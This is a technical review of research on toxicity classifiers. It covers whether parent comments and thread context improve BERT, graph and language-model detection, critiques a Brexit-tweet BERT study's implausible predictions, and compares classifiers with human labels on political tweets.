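The easiest way to give a classifier the parent comment is to join it and the reply into one text, with a special token between them. BERT then processes "I dropped my phone in the harbour trying to photograph a seal" and "You idiot" together, and can use every word of the parent when it interprets each word of the reply. But BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so long threads have to be cut. The model may also flag a polite reply because the comment above it contains an insult.

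Another method uses one encoder to turn the reply into a vector and a second encoder to do the same for the parent comment or the whole thread. This keeps the reply distinct from its context. However, the two vectors are combined only in the final layers, so the model has less opportunity to connect words in the reply with details in the context, such as "idiot" with the phone in the harbour.

Both methods usually treat the context as a flat sequence, even when it contains comments from different branches of the reply tree. A third method, the graph neural network, keeps the branches separate because it passes messages along the reply links.

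### Early null and mixed results

Pavlopoulos and colleagues used their 20,000 Wikipedia comments to try classifiers that joined the text of the parent comment to the comment being judged, and others that encoded the two separately. They tested every classifier against labels from people who had seen the parent comment.

| Classifier | AUC, comment only | AUC with the parent |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on Wikipedia labels made with context | 0.735 | 0.735 joined, 0.745 separate |
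| BERT, trained on 100,000 news comments | 0.781 | 0.817 joined |
| Perspective | 0.793 | 0.819 joined |

The last two classifiers seemed to improve, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded they had no evidence that context helps. Their test could easily have missed a useful gain, because only 1.5% of the comments were toxic, or around 30 in each test set of about 2,000.

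Menini and colleagues found that BERT had a macro-F1 of 0.89 on labels made without context, when it read only the tweet, and about 0.76 on labels made with context, when it also read earlier tweets. The gap remained when they gave both datasets the same number of abusive tweets. The labels made with context are harder to predict, probably because swearing is a less reliable clue to them. Because the labels and the input changed together, the comparison doesn't show whether reading the earlier tweets helped or hurt.

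Anuchitanukul and colleagues made the missing comparison on a corrected version of the same tweets and their context labels. BERT's F1 for toxic tweets was 0.40 with the tweet alone, 0.38 with joined text and 0.41 with the best of three designs for separate encoding. On all five other datasets they tested, joined text did worse than the comment alone. On one of these, a set of Reddit conversations, F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.67, partly because the model had to cut long texts. Even with the best design picked for each dataset, separate encoding never gained more than 0.02 over the comment alone on a full dataset.

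Other studies also had mixed results. *ConvAbuse* (2021), which studied abuse of chatbots, found that two simpler classifiers got worse as they received more of the conversation. *Context-Aware Hate Speech Detection using BERT* (Fakhraei, 2024), a master's thesis, compared classification using the comment alone, the comment with its parent, and the whole thread. Accuracy stayed about the same. Context helped BERT find more of some kinds of abuse, but precision was higher without context.

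### Why labels made without context cannot reward its use

Suppose a dataset contains the reply "You idiot" 100 times, 60 times as an insult and 40 times as a tease. The annotators see only those two words and label all 100 replies toxic. Measured against these labels, a classifier that ignores the parent comment and always flags the reply is 100% accurate, while one that reads the parent and perfectly separates insults from teases is 60% accurate. Fine-tuning on these labels would teach a model to ignore the parent.

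More generally, let *Y* be the label, *R* the reply and *C* its context. If annotators see only the reply, then

P(*Y* | *R*, *C*) = P(*Y* | *R*).

Once a model has extracted everything relevant from the reply, the context adds no information about the label. The parent comment may still help an imperfect model predict a label that a better model would predict from the reply alone.

*Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) reports that information from the parent tweet substantially improved abuse detection in a dataset of 153,144 replies. The labels came from Perspective, which scored the text of each reply. The parent may have helped the models predict that score, for instance because toxic tweets attract toxic replies. But the result can't show that the parent helped the models identify what a reply meant, since a friendly "You idiot" and a hostile one would have had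 the same label.

Labels made with context remove this obstacle, but the gain from context may still be hard to see. If context decides 5% of the labels and a text-only classifier gets half of those right, a classifier that used context perfectly would gain only 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. Xenos and colleagues found that adding the parent comment to the text clearly reduced Perspective's error only on comments where the share of raters who saw toxicity changed by at least 0.2 when context was shown. Over all 10,000 comments, the benefit disappeared.

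They therefore trained a BERT model to find comments whose toxicity depends on context, so that researchers could collect more of them. It had an AUC of 0.80 without the parent comment as input. A short reply such as "NO!!" is evidently ambiguous even to a reader who hasn't seen the parent.

### A graph model on Reddit conversations

The Contextual Abuse Dataset contains about 25,000 Reddit comments from 16 communities known for abuse, and its annotators saw the whole preceding thread. They marked context as necessary for about a third of the abusive comments, so context should help a model more on this dataset than on a random sample of comments. Nouri and colleagues used a balanced sample of 7,210 comments, with 721 for testing.

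The model judged each comment using a graph of what a Reddit user would probably have seen before replying. The graph included the opening post, the five highest-rated direct replies, the highest-rated reply to each of those, and the chain of comments leading to the one being judged. The typical graph had nine comments and the largest had 25. After message passing, the model combined the comment's updated vector with its original one to keep the context from outweighing the comment's own words.

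| Input | F1, average of ten runs |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.745 ± 0.008 |
| Joined text | 0.742 ± 0.008 |
| Separate encoding | 0.749 ± 0.003 |
| Graph, three layers | 0.762 ± 0.006 |

The graph model scored 1.7 percentage points higher than the comment alone, 2.1 higher than joined text and 1.4 higher than separate encoding. The comparison with separate encoding is the fairest test of whether the graph works better than a flat sequence, because both models used BERT. The joined-text model used Longformer, which accepts longer texts, and the choice of language model can affect results far more than context does. When Nouri and colleagues replaced BERT with RoBERTa in the comment-only classifier, F1 fell from 0.745 to 0.633.

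The margins in the table reflect differences between training runs. Each score also has a sampling error of about three points either way, because there were only 721 test comments. The error in the difference between two models is smaller, since both were tested on the same comments. The gain is therefore plausible but needs to be confirmed on more data.

With one layer, the graph model could use at most the comment, its parent and the opening post, yet it achieved half the gain, with an F1 of 0.754. F1 was 0.761 with two layers, 0.762 with three, 0.759 with four and 0.761 with five. The differences between two and five layers were not significant.

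Distant comments mattered in some cases. One abusive comment consisted only of "No u", in a chain of replies that began with a homophobic insult three links up. Models with one or two layers missed the "No u" comment, while those with three or more caught it.

Such cases explain only part of the improvement. Where annotators had marked context as necessary, the graph model was right 74.1% of the time and the comment-only model 70.7%. For the other comments, the figures were 84.2% and 81.7%. The gain was almost as large where people didn't need context, so the graph model may also have learned that abuse tends to occur near other abuse. That would raise its score on this dataset but could also lead it to flag people who object to abuse in a hostile thread.

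### Language models that read the thread

Large language models can read a conversation without special training, and some benefit more from context than fine-tuned encoders, the family that BERT belongs to. *ConVAWG* (2026) tested how well models identify the type of abusive behaviour in artificial dialogues about violence against women and girls. Context helped fine-tuned encoders only a little, but it raised GPT-5.2's macro-F1 from 0.48 to 0.67. The dialogues were designed to display particular behaviours, so their context may be more informative than that of real conversations.

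*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) provides a more realistic test, using Reddit threads in six languages about major events such as the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Three fluent speakers labelled each of almost 3,000 test comments after reading the comments around it. Their agreement on whether a comment might be toxic averaged only 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators. Annotators evidently still disagree about some comments after seeing the conversation, which limits how accurate any classifier can appear.

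Context can even make a language model's errors worse. Yue and Vance tested whether seeing the parent comment, which shows that "you" is simply part of a reply, would correct Claude Haiku's bias against the word. This bias makes toxicity seem to rise with depth. When Haiku saw the parent, the gap between its trend and the human one grew from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level of depth. Among harmless replies where both the reply and its parent addressed someone, Haiku flagged 36% at the first level and 50% at the fifth level or deeper.

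## The BERT study of Brexit tweets

Most of the experiments on context tested classifiers on comments that people had labelled. *Social Media Toxicity Classification Using Deep Learning* had no such labels for its main subject, tweets about Brexit. Its headline score, an AUC of about 0.986, comes from Wikipedia comments. The predictions for the tweets are so strange that they probably reflect a mistake in the procedure more than the tone of the Brexit debate.

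### From Wikipedia comments to tweets

The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base on Jigsaw's Kaggle comments to score each text on each of the six labels. They held back a tenth of the training comments to check its progress. For comparison, they also fine-tuned RoBERTa, DistilBERT and Multilingual BERT, a version that Google trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

They then collected tweets using search terms such as Brexit, #BrexitBetrayal and #StopBrexit. The first collection has about 14,000 tweets from January to April 2019, when Parliament was rejecting Theresa May's withdrawal deal. The second has about 10,000 from October 2019 to March 2020, when Britain held a general election and left the European Union.

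Before classifying the tweets, the researchers kept only those in English and removed emojis, numbers, punctuation and links. They removed the # sign from hashtags but kept the words. They removed emojis because the model had not learned to interpret them from the Wikipedia comments. This cleaning removes some useful evidence, since a laughing emoji can mark an insult as a joke and quotation marks can show that a user is repeating somebody else's words.

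The search terms included #BrexitBetrayal. People who use that hashtag are probably angrier than most people who discuss Brexit, so even perfect predictions would not show how toxic the wider debate was.

### Where the 0.986 comes from

To score the model, the researchers submitted its predictions for the Kaggle test comments, which included no tweets, to Kaggle, which compared them with the human labels. Kaggle divides a test set into two parts and scores each separately. The public score, which competitors can see during a competition, was 0.98561, and the private score, which decides the final ranking, was 0.98603. Each score is the average of the AUCs for the six labels, according to *toxic comments classification*, a project page on GitHub.

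A score of 0.986 is ordinary for this dataset. Hanu and Thewlis, who built Detoxify, reached 0.9864 with a model trained on the same comments. *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification* (van Aken, Risch and colleagues, 2018) reports 0.975 for logistic regression, a much simpler method, using short sequences of characters.

The best system that van Aken and colleagues built had an AUC of 0.983 on the Wikipedia comments, but even with the best threshold they found for each label, its precision averaged 74% over the six labels and its recall 88%. On average, about a quarter of the flags for a label disagreed with the human labels, even though the system was judging the kind of text it had learned from. But some of the human labels were doubtful. When the researchers reread 200 comments that were labelled harmless but that the system had flagged as toxic, they thought 53% were toxic.

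The Brexit paper also gives inconsistent private scores for BERT-base. Its table and its first account of the results give 0.9860, but the sentence comparing the four models gives 0.9890. The higher figure must be a mistake, because the best private score in the competition was 0.9885.

### Three labels for almost every tweet

The researchers report which labels each model gave most often and how many labels a typical tweet received:

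| Model | Private Kaggle score | First collection, about 14,000 tweets | Second collection, about 10,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.9860 | Mostly insult; 7,320 tweets with three labels | Mostly insult; 9,187 with three |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.9845 | Mostly insult; 11,014 with three | Mostly identity hate; 9,495 with three |
| RoBERTa | 0.9772 | Mostly threat and insult; 12,704 with two | Mostly severe toxic; 5,269 with four |
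| DistilBERT | 0.9851 | Mostly toxic and insult; 7,019 with two | Mostly severe toxic; 5,002 with four |

BERT-base gave exactly three labels to about 52% of the first collection and 92% of the second. In the Kaggle training data, only about 10% of comments have any label.

RoBERTa's predictions are even less believable. It marked practically all the tweets in the first collection as insults (13,995) and as threats (14,000). Threats make up 0.3% of the Kaggle comments, and at that rate a collection of this size would contain about 42. A search for "Brexit" also returns news headlines and announcements of votes, hardly any of which would contain threats.

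Other evidence from the period suggests much lower levels of toxicity. Margetts, Vidgen and Hale ran Perspective on 5.1 million tweets sent to British parliamentary candidates in the last week of the 2019 election campaign, during the second collection period. It marked 2% as toxic, compared with 6% of Avalle and colleagues' Facebook comments about Brexit. These samples differ from the Brexit hashtags, and Perspective also makes mistakes, but neither is likely to explain the gap between these rates and a finding that nearly all the tweets were toxic.

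The four models also disagree with each other. BERT-base marked no tweets as severely toxic, whereas RoBERTa gave that label to 9,970 tweets in the second collection. They disagree about nearly the whole collection, so at least one of them must be wrong about many of its tweets. Yet the models' Kaggle scores differ by less than 0.01, so the scores did not indicate how differently the models would label the tweets.

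RoBERTa's labels are also inconsistent between the two collections. In the first, it labelled nearly every tweet as both a threat and an insult, and 12,704 tweets had only two labels, so it could have marked at most about 1,300 tweets, or 9%, as severely toxic as well. In the second, it marked almost every tweet as severely toxic. The Brexit debate did not change enough in a few months to explain this difference.

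The paper also gives inconsistent sizes for the first collection: about 14,000 tweets when it explains the data, but 10,000 when it presents the predictions. The larger figure must be closer to the true size, because Multilingual BERT gave three labels to 11,014 tweets in this collection.

The researchers do not comment on how implausible the totals are. They illustrate the predictions with word clouds of the most frequent words in each class and point out that the toxic class contains words such as "idiot" as well as "Brexit", "party" and "vote". But if a class contains most of the tweets, its word cloud will look much like one of the whole collection, so it cannot show whether the model picked the right tweets.

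### Possible explanations

One possible explanation is the change of material. Wikipedia editors mostly discuss sources, links and deletions, so political tweets may have been unlike the comments the models were trained on, especially after cleaning. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, found that BERT wrongly flagged many more normal tweets when they trained it only on comments about topics specific to Wikipedia. It had apparently learned to associate those topics with harmless comments, so it was more likely to flag comments about other subjects.

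However, the same study suggests that this effect is small when the model learns from the full collection, as the Brexit models did. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko fine-tuned BERT on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tested it on tweets that people had labelled:

| Human label | Share of tweets that BERT flagged |
|---|---|
| Abusive | 94% |
| Hateful | 62% |
| Racist | 35% |
| Sexist | 26% |
| Normal | 4% |

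Moving from Wikipedia to Twitter made BERT miss a lot of racism and sexism, but it wrongly flagged only 4% of normal tweets. Those tweets were not about Brexit, and the researchers used a single toxic label instead of six. Still, it is hard to see how the change of subject could raise the share of tweets flagged from 4% to nearly 100%. It also doesn't easily explain why RoBERTa's results differed so much between two collections of Brexit tweets.

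The threshold is another possible cause. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that gave every harmless comment a threat score of 0.6 and every threat a score of 0.9 would have a perfect AUC of 1.0 for threats, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would mark every comment as a threat. The paper does not give the threshold used for the tweets.

BERT-base's training results make this explanation less likely if the threshold was anywhere near 0.5. The model's average error on the comments held back from training was 0.0374. Assuming this is the usual cross-entropy averaged over all six labels, every score on the wrong side of 0.5 adds a penalty of at least −ln 0.5, or 0.69, so at most 0.0374/0.69, or about 5%, of the scores can have been on the wrong side. A typical tweet got three of the six labels, which means that half its scores were above the threshold. Half the scores on the Wikipedia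 comments could be above the threshold only if it was below about 0.08. That would be an odd choice, though the tweets may also have had higher scores than the comments.

The remaining possibility is a fault in the code. For example, the program that classified the tweets may have loaded the language model without its fine-tuned final layer. An untrained final layer has small random weights, so it gives scores close to 0.5 whatever the text. With a threshold of 0.5, an average of about three of the six labels would score above the threshold. Tweets on one subject have fairly similar summary vectors, so each label would tend to score above 0.5 for nearly all the tweets or for nearly none. Which labels scored above 0.5 would change with a new set of random weights.

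This would explain why the models typically gave two to four labels, why some labels went to almost every tweet, and why RoBERTa's most common labels changed between collections. It fits BERT-base less well, because that model's three most common labels were insult, threat and obscene, in that order, in both collections. The researchers also found that harsh words were more frequent in its obscene class than in the other classes, which suggests that its predictions had some connection to the text. Random weights could produce both results only by luck, though the repeated order could also come from using the same weights twice.

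A fault seems the most likely of these explanations, but this is an inference. The paper links to the public software library the researchers used but not to their own code, and the data are available only on request. Different models may also have gone wrong for different reasons.

The researchers could have narrowed down the causes without labelling anything by hand, by running the same program with the same threshold on the Kaggle test comments. It should have given at least one label to roughly 10% of them. If it had given three labels to most of them, as it did with the tweets, the tweets could not have been the cause.

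### The missing tweet labels

The paper concludes that BERT can predict toxic comments with high accuracy, which reasonably describes its results on Wikipedia comments. Its abstract also says that the model "can efficiently classify and analyze toxic tweets", but nothing in the study supports this. The tweets had no human labels, so the researchers could not calculate the accuracy, precision, recall or AUC of their predictions.

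The researchers acknowledge part of the problem when they suggest, as future work, adding tweets to the training data. They say that people would have to label these by hand, which would take a fair amount of time, and that tweets labelled for toxicity were not available. That may be true of Jigsaw's exact definition, but large collections of tweets with similar labels already existed. van Aken and colleagues had used 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the tests by Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko included tweets from a collection of about 80,000. Either collection could have given a rough idea of how the models performed on Twitter, though not on tweets about Brexit.

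The researchers discuss new labels only as a way to improve the model, not to test it. Training can require many thousands of labelled tweets, but a useful test needs far fewer. They could have drawn 1,000 tweets at random from the two collections and asked three people familiar with British politics to label them without seeing the model's predictions. At 20 seconds per tweet, each person would have needed less than six hours.

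Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 tweets, or 5%, were toxic. A model that flagged all 1,000 would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 5% and an F1 of about 0.10. The margin of error for the precision would be only about 1.4 percentage points, so the sample would easily be large enough to identify a model that flags nearly everything. Measuring the recall of a more selective model would be harder. If it caught 40 of the 50 toxic tweets, its recall would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

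The sample would also help explain the errors. An AUC close to 0.5 on the labelled tweets would point to a fault such as an untrained final layer, because the scores would have almost no connection to toxicity. A high AUC with very low precision would suggest that the model ranked the tweets well but the threshold was far too low. If the AUC was well above 0.5 but clearly below 0.986, the drop would most likely come from the change from Wikipedia comments to tweets.

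## Classifiers checked against human labels on political tweets

Other researchers have collected the human labels that the Brexit study lacked. On political tweets, classifiers have mostly had F1 scores between 0.3 and 0.7 for toxic, uncivil or offensive posts, though people who label the same tweets often agree only a little better than that. Most of these tests date from 2020 and 2021. They covered older classifiers, including a version of Perspective that Jigsaw has since retrained, so they do not show what current language models can do.

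### Perspective on tweets about the news

Saveski and colleagues checked Perspective against human labels before relying on it. They drew 3,000 random tweets from the first five months of their news collection and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to mark each as toxic or non-toxic. The workers were in the United States and had good records on earlier tasks. Three workers judged each tweet using Perspective's definition of toxicity, and the majority decided the label.

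The workers often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha compares their disagreement with the amount that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, as with Cohen's kappa. If a quarter of all the labels were "toxic", two people labeling at random at that rate would disagree on 37.5% of tweets (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). With an alpha of 0.32, two workers would disagree on 25.5%, and a group of three would be split on about 38%.

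The researchers used 600 of the tweets to choose a threshold and the other 2,400 to test it. Perspective had an accuracy of 82%, an AUC of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.63. If false alarms and misses were about equally common, these figures imply that 24% of the tweets were toxic. A program that never flagged anything would then have been 76% accurate.

An F1 of 0.63 looks less poor beside the agreement between people. If two labellers each call a share *b* of the tweets toxic, the F1 of one measured against the other is

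F1 = α + (1 − α)*b*.

An alpha of 0.32 and a *b* of 0.25 give a value of 0.49, so Perspective matched the majority better than one worker typically matched another. However, the majority is easier to match because other workers often outvote one person's unusual judgement.

On the tweets where all three workers agreed, Perspective's accuracy rose to 91%, its AUC to 0.95 and its F1 to 0.73. Some of its apparent errors were evidently tweets on which reasonable people differ. The 0.63 for the full set is the better guide for practical use because it includes those tweets. The researchers drew no tweets from their midterms collection, so the check covers arguments about the news but not those around candidates.

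In *Characterizing Twitter Users Who Engage in Adversarial Interactions against Political Candidates*, Hua, Naaman and Ristenpart (2020) used a stricter threshold, counting only replies that scored above 0.7 as hostile. Their earlier validation had found high precision at that threshold, but they warn that Perspective may have low recall for some kinds of hostility.

### Incivility in Congress

Perspective's weakest result is on tweets by members of the US Congress. *Incivility or Invalidity?* (Gervais, Dye and Chin, 2025) compared its scores with human coders' judgements of political incivility. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's F1 was at most 0.33 at any threshold.

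The low F1 score could mean that the coders were looking for something other than toxicity, or that Perspective is bad at recognizing toxicity in such tweets. A low base rate of uncivil tweets would also reduce the score. If a fraction *b* of the tweets is uncivil, a threshold low enough to flag every tweet gives an F1 of 2*b*/(1 + *b*). Since no threshold scored above 0.33, at most about 20% of the tweets can have been uncivil.

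The real share may be much lower. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) ran Detoxify on US legislators' tweets, with a threshold of 0.82 that the researchers chose after labelling examples by hand. Detoxify flagged 0.8% of the tweets. Incivility is a broader category than toxicity, so human coders would probably find more uncivil tweets than Detoxify flagged.

Ordinary classification errors and a low rate of toxic tweets could explain most of the poor score. When Saveski and colleagues checked Perspective, it caught roughly 63% of toxic tweets and wrongly flagged 12% of the others. If only 5% of tweets were toxic, the same error rates would give an F1 of 0.32, and choosing the best threshold would raise it only a little. So Perspective could have scored little above 0.33 in Congress even if the coders had used Jigsaw's definition.

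There is also good evidence that the difference between toxicity and incivility matters. "The senator is lying to veterans about this bill" contains no rude words, so a toxicity classifier will probably give it a low score, but some coding schemes for incivility have a category for accusations of lying. Members of Congress and their staff have professional reasons to attack opponents this way rather than swear at them.

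The communication scholar Patrícia Rossini compared classifier scores with undergraduate students' coding of several types of incivility in more than 18,000 American and 24,000 British tweets about immigration. Bruns (2024) reports from Rossini's talk, in *Reviewing the Performance of Automated Incivility Classifiers*, that profanity and insults received the highest toxicity scores, while discrimination, hostility and attacks on a person's character did not score highly. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues likewise found, in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, that toxicity models such as Perspective were inadequate for measuring incivility in news.

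Newer models have a similar weakness. Stoll, Yu and colleagues tested BERT, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on more than 24,000 German comments about politicians on X and YouTube. According to TU Ilmenau's *New publication in Communication Methods and Measures* (2025), the models flagged open insults and vulgarity well but often missed stereotyping and discrimination.

A classifier trained on the right concept can still perform poorly. In *Fine-tuning for multi-domain and multi-label uncivil language detection*, Ozler, Kenski and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT separately for five types of incivility in comments on local news. F1 was 0.55 for name-calling, 0.50 for vulgarity, 0.36 for accusations of lying, 0.28 for pejorative language and 0.05 for aspersions. The researchers used the same coding scheme to train and test the models, so a mismatch of concepts cannot explain the low scores. Some types were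 rare, which left the models few examples to learn from and also lowered F1.

Coders could separate the two explanations for the result in Congress by labeling the same tweets once for toxicity and once for incivility. Perspective's disagreements with the toxicity labels would be mistakes. If it performed worse against the incivility labels, after correcting for their different base rate, the additional drop would come from the difference between toxicity and incivility.

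Measuring incivility with a toxicity score can distort research on political trends. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) reported a 23% rise in incivility over a decade in 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress. Hartmann and colleagues list it among the studies that used Perspective's toxicity score to measure incivility without acknowledging that the two differ. If politicians started swearing more but made fewer accusations in polite language, the toxicity score could rise while incivility as a whole stayed the same.

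### Brexit tweets and two groups of labellers

The best evidence that disagreement follows social groups comes from HS-Brexit, a collection of Brexit tweets. Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2021), in *Whose Opinions Matter?*, started with about five million tweets that used the hashtag #Brexit between 22 and 30 June 2016, around the referendum. They searched these for words related to immigration, Islam and xenophobia, such as "refugee", "Muslim" and "deport", removed duplicates and retweets, and randomly selected 1,120 of the remaining tweets.

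Six people labelled every tweet for hate speech, aggressiveness, offensiveness and stereotypes. Three were Muslim immigrants in the UK, and three were a control group of researchers with Western backgrounds. All six agreed on 69% of the tweets, according to *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), which describes a competition that used the data. On some of the others, all three immigrants saw hate and nobody in the control group did, but the reverse never happened.

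Akhtar and colleagues developed a polarization index to distinguish this pattern from ordinary disagreement. If a share *p* of a group answers yes, the group's agreement is *a* = (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when the group is evenly divided. The index for a tweet is then

P = ½(*a*₁ + *a*₂)(1 − *a*),

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the agreement within each group and *a* is the agreement among all six people. If the three immigrants say yes and the three others say no, P is 1. If one member of the control group changes sides, P drops to 0.49. If three of the six see hate but they come from both groups, P is only 0.11. The last case has just as many yes votes as the first, but the disagreement no longer follows the groups.

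Random mistakes would sometimes have produced complete splits in the other direction, so the groups were probably applying different standards. But each group had only three members, so the results can't show how Muslim immigrants in general would judge the tweets, and the control group may have been unusually reluctant to call something hate speech.

Majority voting can hide this kind of disagreement. Suppose every member of a targeted group sees hate in a tweet, nobody else does, and 10% of the available labellers belong to the group. A random panel of three will have a majority from the group only 2.8% of the time, so the tweet will nearly always get the label "not hateful", and a classifier that flags it will be penalised for a false positive.

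Akhtar and colleagues instead took a majority vote within each group and trained a separate BERT model on each group's labels. They also combined the two models in an "inclusive" classifier, which flags a tweet if either model does. They report that using the groups' perspectives improved prediction. The inclusive classifier catches at least as many hateful tweets as either model alone, but also raises at least as many false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on whose labels researchers use as the standard.

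The dataset is too small for precise comparisons. *SafeWebUH at SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) reports that the competition version has 784 tweets for training, 168 for development and 168 for testing. If 10% of the test tweets were hateful, a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

HS-Brexit also covers only one side of the hostility around Brexit. The researchers considered searching for "racist" and "racism", which appeared more than 120,000 times in the original collection, but decided against it because most of those tweets accused British people of racism rather than abusing immigrants. A classifier that does well on HS-Brexit may therefore fail to recognize abuse of Leave voters. The share of hateful tweets in the dataset also doesn't show how common hate was in the wider debate, because the researchers looked for the subjects most likely to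 attract it.

The same competition included 10,753 tweets about Black Lives Matter, an election and Covid-19. Five people from a pool of 819 crowd-workers labelled each tweet as offensive or not, and all five agreed on only 42% of the tweets. The workers were anonymous, so researchers could not check whether the disagreement followed party, religion or ethnicity. HS-Brexit records two backgrounds among its labellers but not how anyone voted, so neither collection can show whether Leave and Remain voters, or Democrats and Republicans, would label the same tweet differently.

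### Offensive tweets in the 2020 US election

Grimminger and Klinger (2021), in *Hate Towards the Political Opponent*, collected 382,210 tweets from six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election to one week after it. Three computational linguistics students labelled a random 3,000 of them for whether they were hateful or offensive and for what they expressed about each candidate.

On the first 100 tweets, two of the students agreed no better than chance about what was offensive, with a Cohen's kappa of −0.02. They discussed their disagreements and rewrote the guidelines to count name-calling as offensive, including nicknames such as "Dementia Joe" and "DonTheCon". Kappa rose to 0.42 in the second round and 0.73 in the third. Kappa was 0.62 when a new labeller used the finished guidelines. One student then labelled the full set and found 352 offensive tweets, or 11.7%.

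Most of the improvement came from agreeing on a rule, which made the labels more consistent. But a different team could reasonably have decided that a mocking nickname for a president is ordinary political speech, and a model trained on that team's labels would learn a different boundary between toxic and non-toxic tweets.

Grimminger and Klinger fine-tuned BERT on 80% of the tweets and tested it on the rest. Its precision for offensive tweets was 52%, its recall 54% and its F1 0.53. The test set contained only about 70 offensive tweets, so the margin of error for recall is around 12 points. A second person with a kappa of 0.62 would have an F1 of about 0.66 against the first person's labels, by the formula used above for Saveski and colleagues' workers. BERT fell short of that score, which is a more realistic target than 1.0.

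Ozler and colleagues had a somewhat better result on tweets from local politicians' accounts, where their BERT model's F1 for name-calling was 0.65, compared with 0.74 on tweets by Russian trolls and 0.56 on comments on local news. In the same study, BERT had an AUC of 0.990 on Wikipedia comments. A version that never predicted three of the six Wikipedia labels had the same AUC in development, which is a good reason to distrust AUC as evidence of how well a classifier works in practice.

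### A newer detector and its test data

In *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies*, Hanley and Durumeric (2025) trained a toxicity detector to study 89.6 million tweets by 43,151 politically engaged Americans. They based it on DeBERTa and trained it on Civil Comments, a collection of 1.8 million comments from news sites. They used contrastive learning, which gives texts with the same label similar vectors and moves the vectors of toxic and non-toxic texts further apart. They also added copies of comments with real misspellings found online, such as "republiican", so that the detector would not depend on correct spelling.

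They tested it on other comments from the same news sites and on 107,620 social media comments collected by Kumar and colleagues, some from Twitter. The table gives macro-F1, with 0.5 as the threshold for toxicity.

| Model | News comments | Social media comments |
|---|---|---|
| Hanley and Durumeric's detector | 0.852 | 0.540 |
| DeBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning | 0.842 | 0.539 |
| Perspective | 0.842 | 0.410 |
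| GPT-4o | 0.579 | 0.591 |

The detector beat Perspective by only one point on news comments, which it was trained on, but by 13 points on social media. Ordinary DeBERTa did about as well as the detector on social media, so the special training made almost no difference there. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that was not fine-tuned for the task, was far behind on news comments but ahead on social media. A researcher who chose a model for tweets based on the news comment results would therefore choose the wrong one.

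The fall from 0.852 to 0.540 may have several causes. The text and the labellers were both different, and each social media comment had five labellers, compared with ten for each news comment. Perspective might also have done better with a threshold tuned for the social media comments.

Neither test set consists of political tweets, which Hanley and Durumeric went on to study. Their detector's scores correlated at 0.87 with Perspective's, which shows that the two tools are similar but not that either is right. The detector flagged about 5.5 million English tweets as toxic, or 6% of the total. If it wrongly flagged 3% of harmless tweets, nearly half of those 5.5 million would be false alarms.

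This uncertainty affects the study's main result, that people who interact with a wider range of political views post more toxic tweets. If the detector tends to mistake heated disagreement for toxicity, people who argue with opponents will look more toxic than they are. Hand-labelling a few hundred tweets from people who interact with a narrow range of views and people who interact with a wide one would show whether the false positive rate differs between the two groups.

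### Criticism, nicknames and new events

Most criticism of politicians is not offensive, even in a heated campaign. In Grimminger and Klinger's data, 73% of the tweets against Joe Biden and 81% of those against Donald Trump were neither hateful nor offensive. But offensive tweets were more common among those opposing a candidate than in the full collection, so a classifier can improve its score by treating opposition as a sign of offence. A classifier that does this will wrongly flag people who criticize a politician without being offensive.

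Motte studied tweets by members of Congress from June 2017 to December 2022, using Perspective's toxicity score as the main measure and adding labels from a language model. The model's instructions described uncivil speech in politics and explicitly excluded respectful criticism. Instructions like these define what counts as uncivil, but researchers still need human labels to check whether the model follows them.

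Recognizing political insults also depends on knowing the event. "Sleepy" is a harmless word on Wikipedia, but in the 2020 election it was part of Trump's nickname for Biden. It was among the ten words most characteristic of offensive tweets and the ten most characteristic of tweets against Biden. In HS-Brexit, many of the tweets that completely divided the two groups contained hashtags such as #illegals and #rapists. Some of the search terms, such as "rapefugee", were slurs that would rarely appear in older or non-political training text.

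Searching for such terms can distort a study's results. Grimminger and Klinger's search list had four mocking nicknames, all for Biden or his running mate, Kamala Harris, and their guidelines counted such nicknames as offensive. The search therefore brought in extra offensive tweets about the Democrats, which may explain why 27% of tweets against Biden were offensive, compared with 19% of those against Trump. The researchers warn that the search terms bias these comparisons.

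Their most striking result concerns models trained on other collections. They tested three BERT models on the same election tweets:

| Training data | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets found with a list of hate speech terms | 75% | 93% | 8% | 0.14 |
| Posts from Twitter and Facebook | 53% | 23% | 20% | 0.29 |
| Election tweets | 54% | 6% | 52% | 0.53 |

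The first model's F1 was below 0.21, the score a program would get by flagging every tweet. The model had scored 0.98 on data like its training data, but more than 80% of the tweets in that collection were hateful or offensive. It had apparently learned to expect most tweets to be offensive, and it flagged nearly everything in a collection where only 11.7% were. The models in the unlabelled Brexit test also flagged nearly everything, but they were trained on comments that were only about 10% toxic, so the same explanation does not fit them.

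The loss of accuracy is sometimes smaller. In the other direction, the model trained on election tweets scored 0.56 on the posts from Twitter and Facebook, the same as the model trained on those posts, but only 0.25 on the tweets found with hate speech terms.

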